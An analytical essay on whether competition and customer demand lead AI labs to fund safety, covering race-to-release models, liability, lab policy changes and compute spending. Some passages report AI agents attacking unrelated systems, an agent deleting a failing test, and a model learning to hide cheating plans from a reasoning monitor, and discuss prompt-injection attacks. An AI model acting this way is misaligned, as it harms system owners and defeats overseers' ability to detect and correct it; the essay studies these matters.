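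A lab with more customers has a stronger incentive to invest in safety. In the example, the training breaks even with 12 firms and makes a profit with 13. Tsoy finds that with enough firms, the lab may do so much safety work that the firms add none of their own. This supports relying on the market, since Anthropic alone has thousands of large customers, and training that saves each of them a little may well pay for itself.

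How a lab charges also affects its share of the firms' savings. If the lab and the firms have equal bargaining power, a lab that charges a flat fee on top of its running costs captures 50% of those savings. In the example with ten firms and γ at 0.5, a lab that adds a markup to every token captures about 41%, because the markup discourages firms from using the model. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from metered use, so it may earn less from such safety work than it could with flat fees.

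Tsoy's main model has no rival labs. A rival would probably help customers bargain for lower fees, and in his formulas a lab with less bargaining power invests less. But a rival would also give the lab a reason to improve its AI model, to avoid losing customers, so the overall effect is unclear.

The model also excludes catastrophic risk. It covers common errors that become rarer as labs and firms add training data, and it assumes that an accident costs the firm something. If an AI system helps a stranger build a weapon, the travel agency may lose nothing and so have no reason to pay for prevention.

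### How much risk will a lab accept?

Rival labs also have to decide when to release a model whose risks they don't fully understand. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) begins with a single lab, which shows how much of the problem exists without competition.

Suppose a new model will earn the lab 10 if it is safe, and give customers a consumer surplus of 20, the value they get beyond what they pay. If it is unsafe, it will do 100 of harm, of which the lab has to pay for 10 and outsiders bear the other 90. The chance that it is unsafe is 30%. For a release lasting one period, the expected results are

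- for the lab: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4
- for society: 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 100 = −9

The lab releases the model, although society would be better off if it didn't. Choi and colleagues show that the lab's incentive agrees with society's when

D/L = 1 + C/B

where D is the total harm, L the lab's liability, C the consumer surplus and B the lab's profit. They set B to 1, which reduces the right-hand side to 1 + C. In the example that side equals 3, so the lab should have to pay for a third of the harm, or 33.3. Its expected result is then −3, exactly a third of society's, and the two are always positive or negative together.

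| Liability | Highest chance of being unsafe at which the lab releases |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 33.3 | 23% (the same as for society) |
| 100 | 9% |

A lab that had to pay for all the harm would be too cautious, because it receives only a third of the benefit. The earlier worked example had the same problem, since the lab couldn't collect the full value of a safety improvement. Full liability also fails for catastrophes too large for a lab to pay for.

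### Why two labs may both release too early

Choi and colleagues then add a second period and a rival. Each lab can release its model now, or test it first and release it in the next period if the test finds no fault. The test never finds a fault in a safe model, but it may miss one in an unsafe model. If a lab releases an unsafe model, it discovers the problem and withdraws the model after one period.

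With low liability, a lab may release too early even without a rival. In the example with a liability of 10, if a perfect test is available and both periods count equally, a single lab expects 11 from releasing the model at once (4 now and 7 later) and 7 from testing it first. The expected value to society is 12 from immediate release and 21 from testing first.

Raising the liability to 33.3 solves this for a lab with no rival, which now expects 4 from releasing immediately and still expects 7 from testing. It may not be enough when there are two labs. The lab that releases first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. If both release together, they split the profits and losses equally. The table shows one lab's expected profit when the tests are perfect and the two models are either both safe or both unsafe.

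| This lab | Its rival | Profit if the leader keeps 80% of the market | Profit if the leader keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | Tests first | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Releases now | Tests first | 2.6 | 3.65 |
| Tests first | Releases now | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| Releases now | Releases now | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the leader keeps 95%, each lab does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both end up with 2.0 instead of 3.5, and society gets 12 instead of 21. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It happens even when liability is set correctly, because each lab is trying to take customers from the other.

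If the leader keeps 80%, a lab does better by testing when it expects its rival to test, and by releasing when it expects its rival to release. Mutual testing and mutual release can therefore both persist, and a rumour that a rival is about to launch could start the race. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to a "fear of missing out".

In this example, with profit set at 10 and perfect tests, the gain from being first is

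10 × (chance that both models are safe) × (leader's share − 1/2)

The labs race if the gain from leading exceeds 3, which is the loss that a single lab expects from releasing early. They both wait if the gain is below 1.5, and either outcome is possible between those figures. If the leader's share is 95% and the two models share the same risks, the gain is 3.15, so the labs race. If the risks were unrelated, the chance that both models were safe would fall from 70% to 49%, and the gain would fall to about 2.2, where either outcome is possible. Similar models make a race more likely because a lead is worth more when a safe rival will arrive later.

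It is unclear how large the leader's share would be in practice. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large one: users' conversations help improve the model, a good model speeds up work on its successor, and customers find it hard to switch. But they also cite Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that user data may help less in some settings, such as when a model soon stops learning much from more of it. Evidence from enterprise buyers is also mixed. They seldom change providers, but PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks soon loses much of its value.

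### When each lab waits for the other

Competition can also delay releases. When two labs' models have the same risks, each lab has a reason to wait and learn from the other's release whether its own model is safe.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that both models are unsafe, and each lab's test catches a fault 75% of the time. Profit and liability are both 10, and the leader keeps only 60% of the market. If both labs release now, each expects to earn 1.0. If both test first, each expects 0.7, because the tests may miss the fault. If only one tests first, it expects 1.6 and its rival expects 0.4. Both labs therefore test first, although each would earn more if both released now.

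This hurts the labs' profits, but not necessarily society. Choi and colleagues show that when the possible harm is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society does best if neither lab releases before testing. In that case, the labs would be waiting for selfish reasons, but society would still benefit.

Whether labs race or wait for each other depends on how dangerous the models seem. In the cases Choi and colleagues study, a race is most likely when the risk is moderate but high enough to make testing worthwhile. As the risk rises further, the labs first become inclined to wait for each other and eventually stop releasing early altogether. Better tests don't always help, because a lab that can rely on its own test has less to learn by waiting for its rival.

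The model covers only the timing of releases, because labs in it can't choose how much to spend on safety. It also assumes that a lab can withdraw an unsafe AI model before it does more harm. That may be true of a chatbot on a lab's own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### What labs have done under pressure from rivals

Anthropic has sometimes accepted delays. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company postponed training a new base model to better protect its weights, according to its prospectus. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue. This delay protected Anthropic's property as well as the public, because a thief with the weights could run the model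 without paying for it.

OpenAI also postponed the launch of its Astra model in September 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Astra still impressed customers enough for Mowshowitz to list it among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its place in the market because of the delay.

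Labs have been less willing to promise delays in advance. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

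Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version dropped the pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies could no longer study how to make AI safe.

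The strength of this argument depends on how much a lab loses by waiting. In the table of two labs, suppose one promises to test first whatever its rival does. If the leader keeps 80% of the market, the rival tests too, because it earns 3.5 by testing and only 2.6 by releasing. If the leader keeps 95%, the rival releases anyway and the careful lab is left with 0.35. Anthropic seems to think its situation is closer to the second case, but nobody has measured it.

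The argument also fits some risks better than others. If Claude refuses to help a criminal, he can use a careless lab's model instead, so one lab's restraint may prevent little harm. But suppose five labs each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of their own model. The chance that at least one does is 4.9%. If one lab stops and the other four carry on, the chance falls to 3.9%, so stopping removes nearly all the risk that lab was adding.

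Anthropic has put a check on its own use of the argument. Sharma notes that when a decision to proceed relies heavily on the risk that other companies' systems already pose, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the report behind the decision.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, to allow a similar adjustment. The revision says OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause narrower than a promise to match the least careful lab, but OpenAI could still loosen its rules because another company was careless.

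Both companies have named rivals as a reason for these changes, but that doesn't prove competition caused them. A company may prefer blaming its competitors to admitting that a promise had become too expensive. Anthropic also cites what it learned about the shortcomings of its earlier policy.

### A call to slow down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task that summer. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

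Amodei proposes three steps: labs would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access immediately, whatever its rivals did, but limits on the pace would have to wait for the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus the same way, writing that pacing is "not something they will do on their own".

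A lab would behave this way if it believed that everyone would be better off testing for longer, but that it would lose by doing so alone. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. Gibson reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. But agreeing in public commits these rivals to very little, and each could still hope that the others would slow down first.

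Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes that labs should pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "very carefully, if at all". But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus presents it as the core of the company's plans and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal. A slowdown that kept the labs in their current order would benefit the leader, so customers and smaller rivals have reason to examine its terms closely.

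An agreement between competitors could also reduce safety. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms that coordinated to maximise their profits would do less safety training, because they would no longer be competing for each other's customers. In the model by Choi and colleagues, however, labs that coordinated would avoid the race and test for longer. An agreement would therefore be more useful if it covered the timing of releases and left labs free to compete on safeguards. Competition law makes such agreements difficult, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

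### Do labs copy each other's precautions?

Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety through what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that Anthropic's reputation for responsible practices attracts talented staff. When recruits accept a job because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

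Recruits may be better placed than customers to reward safety. An AI researcher can judge a lab's published methods better than most buyers can, and learns much more after joining. Labs compete hard for a small number of these researchers, so a good safety record may lower hiring costs even if it brings in no revenue. Staff can also leave in protest. Choi and colleagues cite Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

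Several practices have spread from one company to others. Three months after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. GovAI writes that such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Other companies soon matched Microsoft's copyright promise to business customers, and OpenAI announced its embedded assessments a month after Anthropic's evaluators started work.

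Governments were also pressing for these measures, so competition doesn't fully explain them. Britain asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul the next May to publish frameworks of this kind. The White House accord on outside evaluators came before OpenAI's announcement. The copyright promises are the clearest case of companies copying each other for commercial reasons, because business customers wanted the protection and could check for it in a contract.

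Precautions spread most easily when they are cheap or help sell the product. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, partly as a way to make AI systems follow human intentions. Other labs widely adopted it because it also makes chatbots more useful. A promise to stop training costs a lab much more. Labs that imitated Anthropic's policy could write their own thresholds and conditions, and Anthropic later withdrew the pledge that would have cost it the most.

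Amodei concedes that his strategy has a drawback. A lab influences the others more when it leads, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. To continue to set an example, Anthropic has to keep releasing models strong enough to worry its rivals, which leaves them less time to test their own.

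## Could buyer pressure pay for serious alignment research?

Buyers have far more reason to pay for alignment research that makes a model follow instructions better than for research into whether the model has goals of its own. Customers notice better instruction-following within days. If a lab spends the same money on the second kind of research, they may never see a difference, even if the work prevents a disaster.

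| Alignment work | Who gains | Can a buyer see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Mainly the buyer | Yes, in ordinary use |
| Giving fewer false answers | The buyer and the people it advises | Where somebody checks the answers |
| Resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails | The buyer and its customers | Yes, by paying for tests or suffering an attack |
| Detecting hidden goals | Mainly outsiders | Hardly at all |
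| Overseeing systems more capable than their overseers | Mainly outsiders, but also the lab | Hardly at all |

Overseeing a more capable system is difficult because the people checking its work may not understand it. An engineer can read a 50-line program from an agent, but not 500,000 lines written overnight. Oversight and detecting hidden goals matter most for preventing a catastrophe, so the main question is whether buyer pressure would fund work on them.

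### An agent that misbehaves is a bad product

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI needs no separate safety effort. He compared AI to jet engines, which became very reliable as engineers improved them. He expected better AI systems to be safe because their makers would design them to be useful and controllable. On this view, a company won't buy an agent that sometimes empties its bank account, so labs have to solve alignment to stay in business.

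The history of training on human feedback supports him. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare models' answers, then trained new models on those judgements. People preferred one new model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Training the largest new model this way took about 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI soon made the new models the default for its API customers and later used a similar method for ChatGPT.

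But the same experiments showed that customers were paying for a model that followed instructions more closely. When testers explicitly asked for toxic text, the new model's output was more toxic than GPT-3's. Following instructions more closely therefore protects other people only when the customer means well.

Agents give buyers a stronger reason to pay for alignment, because an agent can do more damage than a chatbot. Suppose a company gives a model a million tasks a year, and ten go badly wrong. If the model only drafts text and each failure costs $100 to fix, the company loses $1,000 a year. If the model can change the company's payment system and each failure costs $50,000, it loses $500,000. A lab that halved the number of failures could charge the company up to $500 a year more for the drafting model, but up to $250,000 more for the agent.

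Labs have made measurable progress on one such problem, prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In August 2025, Anthropic began testing a browser extension with 1,000 subscribers. In its own tests, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. Anthropic said it wanted to make the extension safer before offering it more widely. In November, it reported that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against a new model with new safeguards, and it opened the extension to all subscribers on its most expensive plan.

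The November test used different attacks, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic also might have done this work without commercial pressure. Still, customers wanted an agent that could use a browser, strangers could hijack the first version, and the lab improved it within three months while preparing to sell it to more people.

Labs also depend on their own models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of the computing power Anthropic used for research and development in one week of July. A model that sabotaged this work would harm the lab directly, so labs have a selfish reason to develop better oversight even if no customer asks for it.

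OpenAI has already paid for some alignment research. After its models broke into the systems of the code-hosting company Hugging Face during a test, it began using a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. The company also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The breach and worrying test results for a new model prompted these decisions. They show that a lab will pay for oversight when its own operations are at risk, but they don't show that customers will pay for it.

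### Paying to remove the symptoms

A programmer who finds that an agent deleted a failing test instead of repairing the code will complain, and the lab will train the next model not to do it. That training might make the model try harder to write working code, or it might teach the model to cheat in ways that nobody notices. Either way, the programmer sees the same improvement and would pay the same for it.

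In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, using a monitor that read its written reasoning and often caught it planning to cheat. When they penalised the model in training for the plans the monitor caught, it learned to hide its plans and still cheated much of the time. The experiment didn't involve customers, but a lab that trains against customers' complaints also penalises only the misbehaviour that someone noticed.

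Demand may even make oversight harder. Customers who pay by the token save money if a model reaches the same answer with less written reasoning, but that leaves less reasoning for a monitor to check.

In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, the blogger mhdempsey argues more broadly that "safety lost the market". The essay claims that users turned against preachy models, that labs that put speed first won the customers, and that supporters of safety never persuaded companies to pay extra for it. Anthropic's growth among enterprise buyers is hard to reconcile with this account, although its programming models may explain that growth better than its reputation for safety does. The essay also concedes that the economic case for safety was debatable before agents, which leaves open whether it is stronger now.

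Its argument about research is more convincing. Serious alignment work may require a lab to use its most capable models for safety research rather than product development. A customer waiting for a better programming agent would experience this mainly as a delay.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's prospectus mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem and mentions existential risk only briefly. A company that wants to reassure investors has reason to write this way whatever it believes. But this emphasis also suggests that Anthropic expects investors to care more about problems that could drive customers away than about existential risk.

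### When one lab's failure hurts them all

If ChatGPT can't fix a bug and Claude can, Anthropic can show the customer the difference in a minute. Suppose instead that an OpenAI agent secretly copies a customer's files once in a million tasks. Anthropic can't easily prove that its own agent never would, so the customer may stop trusting agents altogether.

Suppose three labs each sell $10 billion of services a year, and a scandal at one of them leads customers to cut their total spending by $1.2 billion. If customers all blame the right lab, it bears the whole loss. If they can't tell the labs apart, each lab loses $400 million, so the lab at fault bears only a third of the loss. With *n* equal labs, it bears 1/*n* of the loss.

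The incentive is much stronger if customers switch to a rival they consider safer. The lab at fault could then lose $1.2 billion while the other two gain $600 million each. Whether the market punishes unsafe labs therefore depends on whether customers can tell which labs are safer.

A catastrophe would be an extreme case of shared damage. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which labs may keep racing to build human-level AI even when they expect the result to be bad for them on average. A lab that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

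Customers can compare labs on some safety-related behaviour. They can easily see when one model refuses a harmless request that another accepts, so labs compete to reduce needless refusals just as they compete on capability. Some early signs of dangerous goals would also cost customers money. For example, an agent that used a company's servers for unauthorised tasks would run up the company's bill, and might reveal a problem that could later harm many other people. A company that paid to detect this would be protecting outsiders as well as itself.

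### A benefit that people get without paying

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compares AI safety to a stable climate. A public good is something that nobody can keep others from using, and one person's use of it leaves no less for everyone else. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because each company pays the full cost of its own contribution but can benefit from other companies' contributions for free.

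For example, suppose a research project costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The expected benefit is $1 billion, so the project is well worth doing. A large customer that would bear a hundred-thousandth of the losses gains an expected $10,000. Even if all of Anthropic's roughly 11,900 large customers gained that much and put all of it toward the project, they would raise only $119 million. Each customer also gets the protection whether it pays or not, so most would probably pay nothing.

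A lab could have more at stake than all these customers together. If it is worth $1 trillion and the disaster would destroy it, the project is worth $100 million to its owners. A lab worth more than $2 trillion would gain enough to justify paying for the whole project itself. Economists call a group privileged when one member gains so much from a public good that it will pay for the good alone. Blomquist and colleagues apply this idea to states, but it could also apply to a very valuable lab. The lab's owners would then be paying to protect their own property, and customers would contribute only by making the company valuable.

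A lab would also struggle to profit from alignment research whether or not it published the results. If it publishes a better way to detect hidden goals, its rivals can use the method too, and customers have no more reason than before to choose the lab that invented it. If it keeps the method secret, customers can't judge whether it works, and other labs' models remain just as dangerous. A customer who cares about everyone's safety should want the lab to publish, but can then buy an equally safe model from a rival.

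On the other hand, a lab loses little by sharing safety research when customers can't see the advantage the lab is giving up. Sharing also makes an industry-wide scandal less likely. Labs might therefore share safety research quite freely but still do too little of it.

Some safety research does not fit the public-good argument because it also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues treat this overlap as a difficulty for governments, which may want to spread safety methods without spreading dangerous capabilities. But the capability gains give labs a reason to invest, and labs needed no subsidy to adopt training on human feedback.

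Anthropic would profit more than most labs from a market that rewarded safety, but it does not rely on the market alone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to play a larger role.

### Does outside research replace what labs would have funded?

Charities and governments also pay for alignment research, but some of their money may only replace what labs would have spent themselves. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that a lab funds safety until the last dollar spent on it earns as much as the last dollar spent on capability. Under this assumption, a lab may not fund a safety project even if it is profitable. For example, if another dollar of capability research would earn $3, the lab won't fund a safety project that earns $2 per dollar.

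The standard matters only when a lab lacks the resources to do everything profitable. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded supply, according to the company's prospectus. A safety team at Anthropic therefore has to compete for chips with product teams and capability researchers.

Suppose a lab would spend $100 million on resistance to prompt injection, and a charity pays for $20 million of the same work and publishes the results. The lab can now reach the same level of safety with $80 million, and it may put the other $20 million into faster models. Similarly, downstream firms in Tsoy's model do less safety training if the lab has done more.

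The forum post concludes that outside work resembling what labs already do may have roughly zero impact, but it makes an exception for research aimed specifically at catastrophic risk, which labs have less commercial reason to fund. An earlier post, *When is AI safety research harmful*, similarly argues that highly theoretical research adds more than experimental work, because nobody else is likely to do it. These are reasons for charities to fund work that customers won't pay for, not to stop funding safety research.

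The argument also depends on outside research replacing a lab's own, but some outside research makes a lab's safety work more profitable. If a university invented a reliable test for hidden goals, customers could ask for the results, and labs would have a new reason to improve them. The $20 million spent on the test might then lead labs to spend more on safety than they otherwise would.

Researchers' motives can matter as well. The equilibrium post accepts that people who care about catastrophic risk may do better work inside a lab than people who only want good scores on a safety test. A lab that chases scores could hide a problem and end up with a more deceptive model.

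Some labs also won't use good research even when it is free. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, another forum post, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing results. It says that cautious labs have the same incentives, but that their leaders' values protect them. If so, outside research displaces little safety work at a reckless lab, but only because the lab would not have done the work or adopted the results anyway.

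The equilibrium post then compares safety effort to a thermostat: alarming incidents make companies and governments spend more on safety, incidents become rarer, and the effort falls again. Work that prevents small incidents might therefore do little good in the long run, and could even do slight harm by removing warnings that would have led to a treaty. This argument depends on small accidents coming before large ones and on governments learning the right lesson from them. It also gives little weight to the people small accidents would hurt.

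The thermostat is still a fair description of buyer pressure, because customers mostly respond to failures they have heard about. The post argues that labs' commercial reasons to invest in safety have been much stronger since the Hugging Face breach. But if a model behaved well until it could do serious damage, customers would have no earlier failures to respond to.

### What 1% of revenue would pay for

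EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 1% of that depended on customers' belief that Anthropic is safe, about $170 million a quarter would be at stake. If each dollar of sales costs 40 cents to serve, about $100 million of that would be left. The 1% is an illustration, because nobody has measured the true share.

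This money would reward only work that changes what customers believe. If a $5 million advertising campaign improves the company's image as much as a $50 million research project, the campaign is the better investment. The $170 million is also the total at stake, so a lab that customers already consider safe may earn nothing extra by becoming safer.

The best available figure on actual safety spending is weak. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute in the week of July 13–20. Gan points out that this estimate relies on best-effort labels. Counting staff would not be much easier, because the same researcher may work on a model's usefulness one day and its safety the next.

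Converting the 6% into dollars requires more guesswork. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year. At least 73% therefore went to research, internal use and free users combined. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that was research, so the table shows two possibilities.

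| | Amount per quarter | Share of third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at stake if 1% depends on perceived safety | $170 million | 1% |
| Safety compute, if research takes 50% of compute spending | $300 million | 1.8% |
| Safety compute, if research takes 73% | $440 million | 2.6% |
| A third of research compute, if research takes 50% | $1.7 billion | 10% |
| A third of research compute, if research takes 73% | $2.4 billion | 14% |

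The one-third share comes from a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use, a broader category than alignment. The estimates leave out salaries and treat one week in July as typical, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

If they are roughly right, Anthropic already spends more on safety than the 1% would justify. More than 1% of its revenue may depend on safety, or it may have other reasons to spend, such as its duty as a public benefit corporation. It is also unclear how much of the 6% went to detecting hidden goals and how much to problems that customers notice.

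Labs' promises about safety spending have not been dependable. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 it dissolved the team responsible, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised amount. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled every year. If its compute grew at that rate, even an amount equal to 20% of the 2023 total would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

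### How much would customers have to give up?

Gan built an economic model that compares the benefits of more safety research with its cost to customers. In the model, a lab takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan assumes that this path has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

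Raising the safety share to 14.8%, entirely by cutting services to customers, lowers that chance to 58%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If the lab does most of the extra safety research early, the same cut lowers the chance to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the early schedule lowers it to 14%.

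These results come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts, and Gan measures services rather than revenue. But if revenue fell in proportion to services, an 11.5% cut would have cost Anthropic almost $2 billion in the third quarter, more than 11 times the $170 million.

Timing is another problem for buyer pressure. In Gan's model, safety research does the most good before the danger peaks, while customers are most likely to demand it after something has gone wrong.

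A lab could find extra compute for safety without taking it from customers. Anthropic uses so much of its compute for research that Gan concludes slowing capability research would probably be the cheaper source. But buyers keep moving their spending to the newest models, so if they pushed for this, they would be asking the lab to slow down the improvements they are most willing to pay for.

Anthropic could easily find another $170 million a quarter for alignment research, but it could also spend that money on work that would bring in sales sooner. Mowshowitz writes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would bring in another $56 billion to $63 billion before expenses. But the company also has $895.4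 billion of purchase and lease commitments, and it will need rapidly growing sales to meet them.

### Testing whether demand reaches hidden problems

If demand pays for real alignment, misbehaviour that customers can't see should become rarer along with the misbehaviour they complain about. If it pays only to remove symptoms, the misbehaviour they complain about should decline faster than the misbehaviour they can't see.

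Evaluators could test this by choosing a behavior customers dislike, such as faking test results, and preparing two versions of each task: one where a customer would notice the cheating, and one where the model would have good reason to think nobody was checking. They would then compare an older model with its successor. The figures below are invented to show what each view predicts.

| How often the model cheats | Older model | New model, if training fixed the cause | New model, if training removed only the symptom |
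|---|---|---|---|
| When a customer would notice | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| When nobody seems to be checking | 12% | 1% | 11% |

A model that recognised the test could behave well in both versions, so evaluators would also need to examine its inner workings and records of its real use. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are better placed to do this than any customer.

Even a good result wouldn't show that customers had paid for it. To show that, labs would have to publish their quarterly spending on each kind of alignment work. If spending on research into hidden goals rose at labs whose large customers had begun asking about them, and not at other labs, buyer pressure would be the likely cause. The accounts needed for this comparison don't exist yet. Gan notes that Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and assesses it as a whole, not by workload.

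## What has made demand for safety work in other markets, and what would AI need?

Diners can't see into a restaurant's kitchen, and car buyers can't judge for themselves how well a car will protect them in a crash. In both markets, public bodies eventually published results that customers could compare. Software buyers had no such results for security, and software makers neglected it for decades.

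### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had scored restaurants on hygiene for years but did not display the scores. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county voted to put the results in restaurant windows. From January 1998, restaurants got a card with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for a score in the 80s and a C for a score in the 70s.

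Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) compared inspection results and tax records from before and after the change. Beforehand, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. For a restaurant with average sales of about $260,000 a year, an A was worth nearly $15,000. Hygiene scores rose by 5.3%, after allowing for changes in how inspectors calculated them.

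Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Until then, restaurants there could choose whether to show their cards, and their scores rose by 3.9%. This fits the theory that good sellers will disclose voluntarily and that customers will distrust the rest. But Jin and Leslie warn that scores may have risen because owners expected the rule to reach them soon.

They also reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%, which suggested that kitchens were cleaner and inspectors hadn't just become more generous. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) instead attributed the fall to the fading of a large salmonella outbreak that had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. Admissions fell across the region, and applying the original method to neighbouring counties that had never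 changed their grading produced the same apparent effect. When the paper used those counties as the comparison and allowed for separate trends in food poisoning and other digestive illnesses, the estimated effect of the grades was close to zero.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles admissions still appears in comparison with central and northern California, though not with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. But Ho and colleagues had found no significant spillovers of this kind, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994, so the outbreak seems the better explanation.

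Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The grades therefore seem to have changed where people ate and the scores inspectors recorded, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill. The way inspectors grade may be part of the reason. Research by Daniel Ho, cited by the Transparency Policy Project, found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

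The way a grade reaches customers also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco in which posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. An alert shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%.

Restaurant hygiene is an easier problem than AI safety. The person who chooses the restaurant is usually the one who gets ill, so informing customers deals with most of the harm. Inspectors can also measure hygiene risks, such as the temperature of a fridge. A similar grade might work for an AI model's reliability on a common task, such as summarising contracts, but one grade for all uses would work less well. In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie cautions that report cards suit markets where customers want the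 same thing, and that sellers may work to meet the criteria even when the criteria are poor.

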